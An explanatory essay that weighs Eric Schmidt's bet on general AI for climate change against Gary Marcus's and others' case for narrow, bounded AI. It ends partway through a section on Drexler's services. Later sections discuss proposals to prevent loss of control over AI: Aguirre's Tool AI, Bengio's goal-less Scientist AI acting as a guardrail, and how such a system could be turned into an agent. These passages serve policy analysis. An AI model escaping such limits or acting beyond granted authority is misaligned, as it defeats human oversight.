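# Should AI be trusted with problems such as climate change, or kept to narrow tasks?

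## What is being claimed, and what counts as narrow AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data how to do a task instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote out. People disagree about how much of the work on climate change it should do. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, thinks people are too badly organised to meet the climate goals anyway and would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", according to ITPro's *We’re not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* that the bet treats very different forms of AI as one, and that the money might do more good in special-purpose tools. A third camp thinks the obstacle is political. *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change* (Dotson, 2026), written for the Union of Concerned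 Scientists, an American advocacy group, blames fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will, and neither form of AI provides political will.

These positions overlap more than they first appear to. Dotson grants that AI improves weather forecasts and may speed up the search for useful molecules, but still thinks governments are the obstacle. Someone can also prefer special-purpose tools while expecting them to change little. People disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the word "AI" for different things.

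### Narrow systems and bounded deployments

"Narrow" does two jobs in this debate. Sometimes it describes how developers made a system, and sometimes it describes how somebody uses one.

A narrow AI system is a model that developers build and train for one defined task, such as forecasting the weather or matching faces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) gives ranking search results and playing chess as examples, and also counts systems that do "a few very similar tasks" as narrow. A narrow predictive model learns from past cases with known outcomes, such as years of weather measurements. The model produces a forecast, a formula scores the gap between the forecast and what happened, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to shrink the gap. After many repetitions, the forecasts become usable. A narrow system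 can produce surprising results while staying within its task. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the example of a top chess program, which plays moves that no human could foresee but will not generally do anything except play chess.

A general-purpose model attempts any task that a user can describe to it in plain words. Most are large language models, which reply in text. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. Predicting text well draws on many different abilities, so the model can translate, write code and answer science questions, including in ways its trainers did not plan.

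The line between narrow and general AI is less clear than the definitions suggest. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues list its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related problems, such as predicting how proteins interact. A success for this family of systems therefore counts as evidence for special-purpose tools on one list and for general AI on the other. Judged by the task its developers built and trained it for, AlphaFold belongs with the weather model.

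Bounded deployment is the use of any model, narrow or general, for a fixed task with limited tools, data and authority. For example, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes a pilot in which California's grid operator uses large language models to help coordinate requests for planned maintenance. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*, the software supplier trained the underlying models on the operator's past outages, internal dictionaries and procedures. Operators then tested the tool one component at a time, because AI systems hallucinate, or present invented information as fact. The tool looks narrow to the engineer using it, but it runs on a general-purpose model.

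Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on British policing that has not yet passed peer review, argue that any classification must follow "the model, not the wrapper", because the two kinds of system are developed differently. Developers of a narrow system must define what counts as a correct answer before they can train it, so measuring its error rates takes little extra work. An organisation that wraps a language model in an interface can skip that step. Free text is also hard to assess, because every sentence in a summary can be true while the whole misleads by what it leaves out. Forecasters can check a weather model's prediction against the next day's temperature, but if a language model condenses forty grid reports and omits the one failing transformer, nobody finds out without rereading the reports.

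They probably take this too far for the simplest uses. If a language model only copies dates from maintenance requests into a form, engineers can count its mistakes much as they would for a purpose-built tool. But the general point is right, and it means that an argument for narrow systems may not apply to bounded deployments. We have reason to trust a weather model because we can measure its errors, but that reason gives little support to a language model that is only allowed to summarise grid reports. The summariser is less worrying because it has no authority to do damage, which isn't true of a weather model connected directly to the controls of a power station.

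Not everyone who wants AI tightly controlled wants only narrow systems. Aguirre prefers "Tool AI", which serves tasks people have chosen and does not pursue goals of its own. His version combines general-purpose models with narrow ones under guaranteed human control.

### From answering to acting

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions with tools, without a person approving each step. Developers usually make one by running a language model in a loop. A program gives the model a goal, the model outputs an action (such as searching the web, querying a database or running code), and the program carries out the action and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. A weather model returns numbers and a chatbot returns text, but an agent can change files, send messages and make purchases.

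If a person reviews and approves each action before it takes effect, engineers say there is a "human in the loop", and the system falls outside the definition just given. Suppliers use the word "agent" more loosely. The four components of the California pilot are called agents, but whether they meet the definition depends on how much they are allowed to do before an operator reviews their actions.

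How much AI systems may do is a question of delegation, which means handing them part of the work on a problem. A single electricity grid can show every degree of delegation, for example on a hot evening when demand is rising and solar output is falling.

The smallest task to delegate to AI is prediction. For example, a model forecasts how much power the grid will need at seven o'clock, and people do everything else. The next step up is advice, where software recommends a response in real time, such as starting a plant or drawing on batteries, and the operator chooses whether to follow it. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning both for better forecasts and for this kind of advice.

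Designing means producing something new for people to judge and build. For the grid, this could be the route of a transmission line, a cheaper battery chemistry, or a tariff that rewards households for charging cars at noon.

A system that acts reroutes the power itself, in pursuit of a goal the operator has set. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power* reports that the California software would at first only automate the analysis of outage data, but could eventually trigger decisions about power flow as events unfold. Grids have long had equipment that acts without human approval, such as protective relays, which cut off a line when the current passes a limit. But an engineer wrote the relay's rule and can read it, which isn't true of a language model's weights.

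Deciding means choosing what the grid should aim for, including which districts lose power first if supply falls short and how much more households should pay for lower emissions. Better data helps with these questions but cannot answer them, because the answers depend on what people owe one another.

The degree of delegation and the kind of model vary independently. A crude forecaster can control a battery, while even the most capable language model may be used only for advice. Advice can also become action in practice, because people tend to trust automated outputs without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias. An operator who accepts every recommendation has effectively let the system act. The claim that "AI will solve climate change" leaves open how much is delegated. It could mean that AI designs a better solar cell or that AI decides who pays for the panels, and evidence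 that it can do the first is hardly evidence that it should do the second.

### Capability, reliability and open-ended goals

Capability is what a system can do at its best, or on average over a test. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it performs, and how bad its failures are. Equally capable systems can easily differ in reliability. Suppose two agents each complete half of the attempts in a test. One always succeeds at the same half of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so its user soon learns what to give it. The other has an even chance of succeeding at every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of outcome consistency on which the first agent scores one and the second scores zero.

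Rabanser and colleagues took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They ask whether a system gives the same result when run again, whether it holds up when conditions change, whether its stated confidence indicates when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. They leave harm out of their overall score because an average would understate the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. On this account, a very capable system can be less reliable than a modest one working within its range.

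An open-ended goal has no agreed test of success and no fixed list of permitted means. Forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand to within two per cent is not an open-ended goal, but cleaning up the grid is, until somebody decides the deadline, who pays, and whether closing a plant that employs half a town is allowed. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, "open-ended domains", for settings with too many possible situations for developers to test them all. City driving is an open-ended domain with a fairly clear goal, while climate policy is open-ended in both senses.

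### The climate facts that matter here

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat. Long-term warming depends on cumulative emissions, the total released over time, because much of the gas stays in the air for centuries. Any limit on warming therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount that humanity can still emit before passing the limit, so it matters when cuts begin. Dotson compares two simplified paths to zero emissions for the United States. In one, cuts begin immediately and finish in 2050. In the other, the country waits for a breakthrough, perhaps from AI, and then cuts steeply. Waiting produces more than four times the emissions. The exact multiple depends on the dates Dotson chose, but waiting would produce more emissions with other dates too, and a solution that arrives in fifteen years would have to make up for what was emitted in the meantime.

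Emissions also come from many sources, including power stations, vehicles, farms, heating and steelworks, and no single invention covers all of them. Clean electricity, for example, would not stop limestone from giving off carbon dioxide when it is heated in a kiln to make cement. Friedman (2026) notes in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* that China recently extended its carbon market, in which firms need permits for what they emit, to steel, cement and aluminium.

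Tackling climate change also requires many actors to work together. Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it comes from, so each country bears the cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else. This gives each country a reason to wait for the others. Elsayed-Ali (2025) observes that many of the technologies for reaching net zero, the point at which people add no more greenhouse gas to the air than they remove, already exist, but that conflicting political, economic and financial interests hold back their use. Treating disease often requires less coordination, because a patient who takes a new drug can recover whether or not the country next door approves of it.

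### Where the views part

Five questions do most of the work in separating the camps.

1. What is the bottleneck? If the world lacks knowledge, more capable AI might supply it. Friedman calls climate change a "willpower problem", and imagines a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, that costs $15 trillion and reads humanity's own research back to it. The awkward possibility for both sides is that the two are linked, since cheaper technology makes cuts easier to vote for.
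2. Does capability bring reliability? Anyone who reasons from rising test scores to trust in long, unsupervised projects needs the answer to be yes. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system proves in practice.
3. Can anyone state the goal? A machine that optimises needs a target, and Dotson doubts that people can reduce the trade-offs between cost, reliability, fairness and emissions to one.
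4. Do the benefits exceed the energy cost? The answer depends on which AI is on the scales. Marcus and Dotson both argue that language models for the general public drive the growth in energy use, while specialised climate tools take a small share. If they are right, carbon that a forecasting model saves is a poor excuse for a chatbot's power plant, and the chatbot's appetite is no reason to give up the forecasting model.
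5. Do limits on scope work? The case for bounded tasks assumes that people can draw the limits in the right place and then keep to them, with a model that may be able to do far more than the task requires and an employer who would like it to.

Good answers to all five questions would not settle who has the right to decide. Marcus objects that a few billionaires and the companies they lead should not place a bet of this size on everyone's behalf. The same objection applies to handing the decision itself to AI. An AI system could design an excellent carbon tax, reliably and on very little electricity, but nobody would have given it the right to impose one.

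## The case for trusting general AI with climate change and similar problems

### Who promises what

Technology leaders disagree about what AI will do for the climate more than their critics acknowledge. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes the boldest claim. In *The Intelligence Age*, an essay published on 23 September, Altman (2024) argued that AI had brought humanity to the threshold of superintelligence. Fortune (2024) quotes him listing "fixing the climate", alongside founding a space colony and discovering all of physics, as a triumph that will "eventually become commonplace". He expects this to happen "incrementally", through AI together with "abundant energy". The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* reports that he thinks superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days", though he admits that it may take longer.

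It is unclear whether Eric Schmidt was betting on AI to solve climate change or only to offset its own energy use. At an AI summit in Washington in October 2024, an interviewer asked him whether the industry could meet AI's energy demand and still keep pace with climate goals. He said better batteries and power lines would help, but AI's growth would outweigh the savings, and TechSpot quotes him as sure that "we're not going to get there through conservation". He ended his answer by betting on AI "solving the problem" over what ITPro quotes as "constraining it and having the problem". "The problem" could be climate change, as Marcus took it, or AI's demand for power, which the interviewer had asked about. On the second reading, AI can at best cancel out its own emissions, and the world still misses its climate goals. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses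 climate goals* reports that Schmidt does expect AI to help with the climate crisis itself, so the larger claim is the one worth testing.

In *The World Needs More Intelligence*, a letter of 31 January, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng (2024) wrote that intelligence, including the artificial kind, has "a significant role to play" in problems such as climate change. The subheading above the letter is a stronger call to "double down on AI", but Ng never says in the letter that AI will provide the solution.

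Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most large AI models run on. He told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in September 2026 that there was "no question" that people would burn a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years' time. He still advised anyone who wants "to turn a corner on climate change" to "lean into AI", as Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) reports. He didn't know which energy source would make that possible, but named solar, nuclear, fusion and hydro as possibilities.

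Jacobin quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wondering in January 2025 whether AI might deliver the "perfect battery", and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hoping for carbon removal, clean energy technology and lab-grown meat. Both hope AI will speed up progress on climate change. A better battery makes it easier to give up oil, but people still have to build the battery factories and close the refineries.

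At Davos in January 2026, Schmidt said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the general intelligence of a human, would take longer than most experts believe, according to El País's *Eric Schmidt* (2026). *Nekdanji šef Googla*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, adds that he put superintelligence 10 to 20 years away. In a talk that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in March, he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves better without human help, was "not happening yet".

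### Research is the bottleneck

These remarks contain the makings of four arguments, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others. The one closest to Ng's letter runs like this:

1. The world lacks clean technologies that are good and cheap enough to displace fossil fuels in time.
2. The main thing holding those technologies back is a shortage of skilled research.
3. AI makes skilled research cheap, and more computing power makes the AI better at it.
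4. So building and running more AI is among the best ways to cut emissions.

Much of the third premise comes from Ng, who argues that a good doctor or a patient tutor is expensive because knowledgeable people cost a great deal to feed, raise and train, and that AI could make the same skills cheap for everybody. The part about computing power comes from Altman. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that deep learning, the method behind today's models, "got predictably better with scale", and that the more computing and data are available, "the better it gets at helping people solve hard problems".

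Schmidt describes how AI could make research cheap. He imagines a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers that switches on AI agents able to do the same work. The agents need no salaries or housing, so the company can run as many as its electricity supply allows, perhaps a million. According to the Singju Post, he calls this the "San Francisco consensus" because almost everyone he knows there expects it to lead to superintelligence within two or three years.

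But Schmidt's agents are doing AI research. An agent with an idea for improving an AI model can write the code, run it and get a score. To test an idea for improving a battery, somebody has to make the battery and charge it a thousand times. Amodei himself accepts that intelligence cannot speed up every part of such work.

All three premises are empirical, and people dispute the first two most. Friedman and Elsayed-Ali, for example, think the world already has much of the technology it needs. Even if they are partly right, cheaper research would still help as long as research is one of several bottlenecks. But the "among the best ways" in the conclusion becomes hard to defend, because it depends on how narrow the other bottlenecks are.

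### A plan that needs less agreement

Schmidt's own reason for the bet was political: people are "not organized" to meet the climate goals. The economist Roubini has made a similar diagnosis, writing that politics is "too dysfunctional" to deal with even the most obvious risks, including climate change. The argument from there is:

1. Cutting emissions by political means requires many governments to accept costs together and to keep accepting them after elections.
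2. They have mostly failed to do this and will probably go on failing.
3. A clean technology that is cheaper than fossil fuels spreads without any agreement, because people want to buy it.
4. A plan that needs fewer parties to agree is more likely to work.
5. So it is better to bet on AI inventing such technologies than on governments changing.

I think this is the strongest of the four.

How well the argument works depends on the invention. Hassabis's battery fits the third premise, because a carmaker would buy a cheaper battery whatever governments agreed. Carbon removal doesn't fit, because a firm that pulls carbon dioxide out of the air has costs and little to sell unless a government pays. Jacobin points out that carbon removal grows a thousandfold within two or three decades in recent climate models, even though nobody makes money by deploying it. Ng has suggested that AI could improve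 the science of stratospheric aerosol injection, cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Spraying would need more agreement than almost anything else, because one country could start it and every country would be affected.

The AI build-out needs agreement too, because new power stations and transmission lines require permits and some public consent. Schmidt told the American Congress that the country would be about 92 gigawatts short of power between now and 2030. He compares this to roughly 60 nuclear plants, while the United States is building "essentially zero or one". In a commentary for Fortune, Schmidt (2026) warned that if people believe a technology "is being built on their backs", the backlash is difficult to reverse.

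The second premise combines a forecast that governments will miss their targets with a judgement that missing them counts as failure. That judgement depends on the standard used. A country that reaches net zero ten years late, for example, has broken its promise but has still prevented a lot of warming.

### The price of delay

Disease gives the clearest version of this argument. Suppose an illness kills 100,000 people a year, and AI research would produce a cure in 2035 if left alone but in 2037 under tight constraints. The constraints would then cost up to 200,000 lives. Nobody would ever know which patients an earlier cure would have saved, so the cost is easy to overlook. In general form:

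1. AI under fewer constraints would bring life-saving discoveries sooner.
2. People who die waiting for a discovery count as much as people whom AI harms.
3. More people would die from the delay than the constraints would protect.
4. So the constraints cost more than they are worth.

Schmidt uses this reasoning when he contrasts betting on AI with constraining it "and having the problem". The first and third premises are empirical, and the third compares two forecasts that nobody can make with much confidence. The second is a value judgement. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, so they would accept some delay even if it meant more deaths overall.

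The argument about the harm of delay also counts against waiting for AI to solve climate change. Dotson's comparison of cutting emissions now with waiting for a breakthrough is an argument of this kind. Anyone who uses the argument to defend AI therefore has to show that countries can build AI and cut emissions at the same time.

"Constraining AI" also covers very different policies. A limit on data centres for consumer chatbots need not slow down a protein model. And Huang accepts that some delays are worth it. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports him saying that laboratories that can't control their models shouldn't release them.

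### General systems overtake specialised ones

The remaining argument is about where to spend the money:

1. Systems that learn from large amounts of data and computing have repeatedly beaten systems that experts built around their own knowledge of a field.
2. General-purpose models are now overtaking specialised models in the same way.
3. Climate research resembles the fields where this has happened.
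4. So a general model will soon do better than the specialised climate tools that people could fund today.

All the premises are empirical. In support of the first, Altman claims that deep learning can "truly learn any distribution of data", meaning the underlying pattern in any kind of data. Schmidt's favourite example is Go, a board game with too many possible positions for ordinary software to search. In 2016 he flew to Korea, where he found the Korean side certain that they would beat DeepMind's program, and watched the program win.

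However, that program only played Go, and AlphaFold only predicted protein structures. In both cases, engineers succeeded by using a general method to build a narrow system. The special-purpose climate tools that Marcus would rather fund can use the same method, so these successes are no reason to prefer a general-purpose model. The second premise needs its own evidence. Programming provides some, but direct comparisons in weather and materials have to be considered separately.

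### How strong the recent evidence is

Schmidt's examples from March 2026 are mostly about software. A programmer at a start-up he is involved with writes a description of what he wants and a test that scores each attempt. He turns the system on at seven in the evening and finds the work finished at four in the morning. Schmidt reckons the same job would have taken ten Google programmers six months. He was also struck that AI had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run.

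These two examples deserve different amounts of trust. Anyone who has the compiler's code can run it on thousands of test programs and see whether it works. The story about the start-up depends on the word of someone connected to the company. The same distinction applies to mathematical results. If a proof is written in a formal language, software can check every step, and readers only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Specialists have to check a proof written in ordinary prose, however capable the model that wrote it.

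Protein structure prediction remains AI's best-checked success in the natural sciences, because laboratories can determine a protein's shape by experiment and compare it with the prediction. One of the hosts at Schmidt's talk said that AI does in an hour what used to take a doctoral student four years. Jacobin, which is critical of the industry, accepts this achievement and adds that AI now outperforms people on some of the hardest tests available. But these tests measure how well AI answers questions that somebody has already answered, which is only part of research.

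The evidence is stronger in some fields than others because, according to Schmidt, the overnight method works "if you can define the evaluation function", the test that scores each attempt. Code and formal proofs have one. A battery material has several, such as cost and energy stored per kilogram, although measuring them takes a laboratory. There is no agreed evaluation function for a fair carbon tax. The recent results therefore give good support for delegating battery design, but very little for delegating decisions about climate policy.

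They also make part of Marcus's reply to Schmidt out of date. Marcus complained that language models couldn't reason reliably about puzzles in which a farmer ferries animals across a river, but failures on those puzzles are a poor guide to the abilities of systems that can work on software all night. His other complaint, that the great benefits of AI were still "promissory", holds up better on climate. Altman, Huang and Schmidt all talk about what AI will do for the climate, but none of the remarks above mentions a large cut in emissions that a general-purpose model has already produced.

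### Schmidt's bet in numbers

Schmidt gave no odds for his bet. One way to examine it is to compare expected values, where an expected value is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. The numbers here are illustrative and are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2026 and 2050.

Suppose that free growth of AI has a 30% chance of producing technologies that cut world emissions by 10 billion tonnes a year, about a quarter of the current total, and that AI required to stay within climate goals has a 20% chance of producing them. If the technologies take effect in 2036, at the early end of Schmidt's range for superintelligence, they save 140 billion tonnes by 2050. Free growth raises the chance of this by ten percentage points, so it adds 14 billion tonnes to the expected savings.

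Against that, suppose free growth adds 10 billion tonnes from AI's own energy use. For scale, ITPro cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that data centres would emit 2.5 billion tonnes through 2030, three times the figure without generative AI. That makes generative AI responsible for about 1.7 billion tonnes, and 10 billion by 2050 allows for further growth. The bet then comes out ahead by 4 billion tonnes. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

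| Assumption | Expected saving | Added emissions | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 14 | 10 | +4 |
| Constraints cut the chance from 60% to 30% | 42 | 10 | +32 |
| Constraints cut the chance from 30% to 29% | 1.4 | 10 | −8.6 |
| The technologies take effect in 2046 | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Other climate efforts weaken by 1 billion tonnes a year | 14 | 34 | −20 |

The case depends mostly on three inputs. The first is how much constraints change the chance of a breakthrough. A very high chance of success doesn't help Schmidt's case if constrained AI would succeed almost as often. Marcus's preference for special-purpose tools matters here because, if those tools could find the battery using a fraction of the power, the difference is close to zero.

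The second is the date superintelligence arrives. The spread in Schmidt's own range of 10 to 20 years is enough to turn a small win into a loss, even before allowing time to build anything. If superintelligence arrives in 2036 and the factories take another ten years, the result is the same as in the 2046 row.

The third question is whether betting on AI weakens other efforts. Warming depends on cumulative emissions, so every tonne still matters after a target has been missed. Governments that relax because they expect AI to solve the problem would therefore do real damage, even if they were never going to reach net zero on time. Schmidt's remark that we will miss the climate goals anyway makes it seem, wrongly, that weakening other efforts would do no harm.

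Doubling AI's own emissions would also make the starting case negative. That input is easier to handle than the other three because people can meter the electricity as they go and change course, whereas they have to guess the others in advance.

The calculation also leaves some value judgments open. In the starting case, free growth has a 70% chance of producing no breakthrough and 10 billion extra tonnes of emissions. Someone who dislikes gambling with other people's climate could refuse that bet even though its average result is positive. Counting tonnes also treats emissions in 2030 and 2049 alike. Jacobin compares Huang's optimism to the models of the economist William Nordhaus, who gave future damage much less weight than present costs because he expected future people to be far richer. Anyone who shares that view will find waiting more attractive. A full comparison would also have to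 include the other things AI might do, from curing diseases to causing accidents.

### The people making the case stand to profit

Marcus objects that Schmidt has a large stake in the companies building AI. Schmidt later mentioned in the March talk that he had started a data centre company with friends, so limits on AI's power use could cost him money directly. Huang's company sells the chips and was worth roughly $5 trillion in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (2026). Altman, Hassabis and Amodei run companies that build the models.

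These financial interests don't make any of the premises false. Whether cheap research leads to better batteries depends on chemistry, not on who sells the computers. The conflict of interest matters when the speaker's word is the only evidence. If Schmidt had put the chance of a breakthrough at 30%, nobody could check the figure, and his investments would be a good reason to discount it. They are no reason to discount a compiler that passes its tests, because the tests are evidence beyond his word. These men also say things that don't help them sell anything, such as Huang's admission about fossil fuels and Schmidt's view that AGI will take longer than his friends in San Francisco think.

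Some economists without conflicts of interest make some of the same claims. Jacobin, which wants AI under public control, calls boosters like Huang "not necessarily dishonest" and cites a team led by Nicholas Stern at the London School of Economics. Stern's team thinks AI could improve weather forecasts, make solar and wind power more efficient, and help alternative proteins compete with meat. That supports the claim that AI can speed up climate work, though Altman's claim about fixing the climate goes much further. Marcus doesn't treat the conflict of interest as decisive either, giving it one sentence and spending the rest of his reply on the bet itself.

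## The case for keeping AI to bounded tasks

People who want to keep AI to bounded tasks have three reasons. Some think special-purpose systems do more good for the money and electricity. Others worry because they expect general-purpose systems to become extremely capable. A third group mainly wants to be able to check the work. The distinction matters as models improve. A much more capable language model next year would weaken the first argument and strengthen the second, but someone who couldn't check the old model's work probably couldn't check the new model's either.

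### The AI that helps and the AI that gets the money

In his reply to Schmidt, Marcus expects generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes videos, to do little for the climate because it struggles with open-ended problems and with rare situations on which there is little specific data. Climate policy is open-ended, and there are no past cases to learn from because no country has yet run a large industrial economy without fossil fuels. Specialised AI might help more, but it gets little of the funding.

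Marcus cites two researchers in support, the machine learning pioneer Thomas Dietterich and Sasha Luccioni, who has studied AI's environmental costs extensively. By Marcus's account, Dietterich's point is that language models are not the AI we need for climate change, and that using them for it risks serious harm to the climate.

Narrow AI systems can take far less computation than general ones. According to *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay on the Keep The Future Human website, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One example can't show that narrow systems always need so little, and this one leaves out the computation needed to run a model for millions of users. But it lends some support to the idea that a special-purpose tool could find Hassabis's battery using much less power than a general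 model.

Marcus says only that moving money from chatbots to special-purpose climate AI "might make more sense", and he wants independent scientists to examine the odds and the costs before anyone makes such a large bet.

Moving money from chatbots to special-purpose models, such as flood forecasters, has two problems. First, much of the money behind chatbots comes from companies and investors who expect a return, and they won't necessarily pay for flood forecasts if they lose interest in chatbots. Governments and charities could make the switch, but they control different funds. Second, general-purpose models help people build special-purpose ones. Twyman's *Is AI Already Conscious?* quotes a post in which Marcus calls generative AI a net negative for society but makes an exception for coding, "where there is clear value". A flood forecaster is largely code, so a team with a good coding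 model may finish one sooner.

### Which of Marcus's claims have held up

Some of what Marcus wrote in 2024 is out of date, including the river-crossing puzzles and his complaint that none of the promised breakthroughs had arrived, which no longer holds for mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. These are the company's own claims, but Marcus had already accepted by February 2026 that language models sometimes solve open problems in mathematics.

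He also wrote that scaling, which means training bigger models with more data and computing power, was the only strong method anyone had. But a second method was already emerging, in which developers train models to work through many steps before answering. Aguirre reports that on a test of doctoral-level science questions, GPT-4o, which answers directly, scored 56%, while the reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 78% and 88%. Human experts average 70%.

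The new method uses a lot of computing too. By Aguirre's rough estimates, o3 used between 1/20,000 and 1/2,000 of the computation that went into training GPT-4 on a single puzzle. So Marcus was wrong that scaling was the only method, but right, at least for the models of that time, that better answers would take more power.

He correctly predicted that if GPT-5 wasn't "magic", companies would try for GPT-6. When GPT-5 arrived, Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5*, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and OpenAI went on to build GPT-6. The mathematics results suggest that the extra effort achieved more than he expected.

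Marcus now accepts the test results but disputes what they mean. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, argues that success on individual, often well-known tasks isn't general intelligence, which would require dependable performance in unfamiliar situations. In a New Year 2026 interview with the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제 (Asia Business Daily), he called language models an extended form of imitation and said they still make frequent mistakes, even in programming. He thinks AGI is possible, but only after researchers combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. In October 2025, he told an audience at the Royal Society that the link between scale and ability is an observed trend, not a law of nature, and has begun to weaken, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

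So the claim about rare situations is still in dispute. It can't be settled with test scores, because it depends on how consistently systems perform outside tests. Researchers now measure that consistency separately.

Marcus's most recent warnings are about danger. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) appeared on the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI. A week later, Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reported that he predicted loss of life and called the White House's safety frameworks insufficient. This largely fits his older view, because unreliability can make a system dangerous, as cleverness can.

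*We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a Live Science opinion piece by an AI specialist at the University of Surrey, argues for "artificial specialized intelligence" such as AlphaFold2 and the weather model WeatherNext 3. These systems work in fields where people can measure performance and where the benefits justify the costs. On this view, even a brilliant language model could be a poor purchase if nobody can tell how much good its output does.

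### Four ways to limit a powerful system

Aguirre, Bengio, Drexler and Suleyman expect the opposite, that AI will become extremely capable, but they disagree about what should be left out of it.

#### Aguirre's Tool AI

Aguirre sees the danger in combining autonomy (acting without a person's involvement), generality (working across many fields) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A system with only one of these has an obvious limit, as with a small chatbot that acts only when someone asks it a question. A system with all three at or above the level of top human experts could choose its own steps, in any field, better than the people supervising it. He would forbid that combination, but allow systems with two of the properties if people made a major effort to manage them.

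Keep The Future Human calls for a guarantee when Tool AI acts by itself. It defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, plus a reason to believe that number, as engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields. For a program that controls flood pumps, this might be a maximum rate of wrong shutdowns, backed by a test record or a mathematical proof. Engineers can prove such properties for short programs, but not yet for large neural networks.

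Governments would enforce the limits by capping the computation developers may use to train and run a model. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm and would have to pay even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection.

All this would still permit superhuman narrow systems, question-answering systems that take no actions, and general systems at about human level. It would also permit AI to help with climate politics. Aguirre calls climate change a coordination problem and suggests AI could model each party's incentives, look for agreements that leave nearly everyone better off, and help the parties build trust and make commitments.

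He admits that cures for disease would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". But he replies that humanity can always build the more powerful systems later, once someone can guarantee that they are safe, whereas a catastrophe may be impossible to undo. That is a good reply for people who will still be alive then, but it doesn't help patients who die in the meantime.

He also admits that the forbidden combination is hard to avoid, because pushing one of the three properties very far tends to raise the others. Driving, for example, looks like a narrow task, but a car needs broad knowledge of the world to do it reliably enough.

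#### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, proposes building AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. They argue that removing one would prevent most kinds of loss of control, because a system needs all three to be dangerous in this way. Their proposed Scientist AI has no goals and can do almost nothing except answer questions with probabilities. They limit both its goals and its affordances in case one limit fails.

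The system would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and gives each a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

Theories get more weight the better they fit the data and the shorter they are. An inference machine then answers a question by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions.

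Suppose an engineer asks whether taking more water from a reservoir would harm the river below it. Two theories fit the records equally well, but one puts the chance of harm at zero and the other at 60%. If the theories are equally long, they get equal weight and the answer is 30%. If the 60% theory is one bit longer, it gets half the weight of the other, and the answer falls to 20%. A neural network trained in the ordinary way may settle on either theory, because both fit, and could predict with great confidence that there is no risk.

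Researchers could do a great deal of science with this design, using it to generate hypotheses and choose experiments, for example on battery materials, without an agent running the laboratory. It could also act as a guardrail, estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Bengio and his colleagues also accept some narrow agents, such as a self-driving car or a drug-discovery robot, if the agent's limited abilities keep the risk small and it can act only within its own field.

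"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" concedes that a user could turn Scientist AI, the non-agentic system it proposes, into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and then doing it. The paper also says that researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on short theories within particular fields, using networks much smaller than today's leading models. Scientist AI is a research plan and can't yet compete with commercial products.

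#### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler's older proposal limits what each AI system does, but not what it knows. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of AI services, including some that develop new services as people need them. Together they could do anything a single general agent could do. In a 2018 talk published by Effective Altruism, Drexler said that agents are "not central, they are products".

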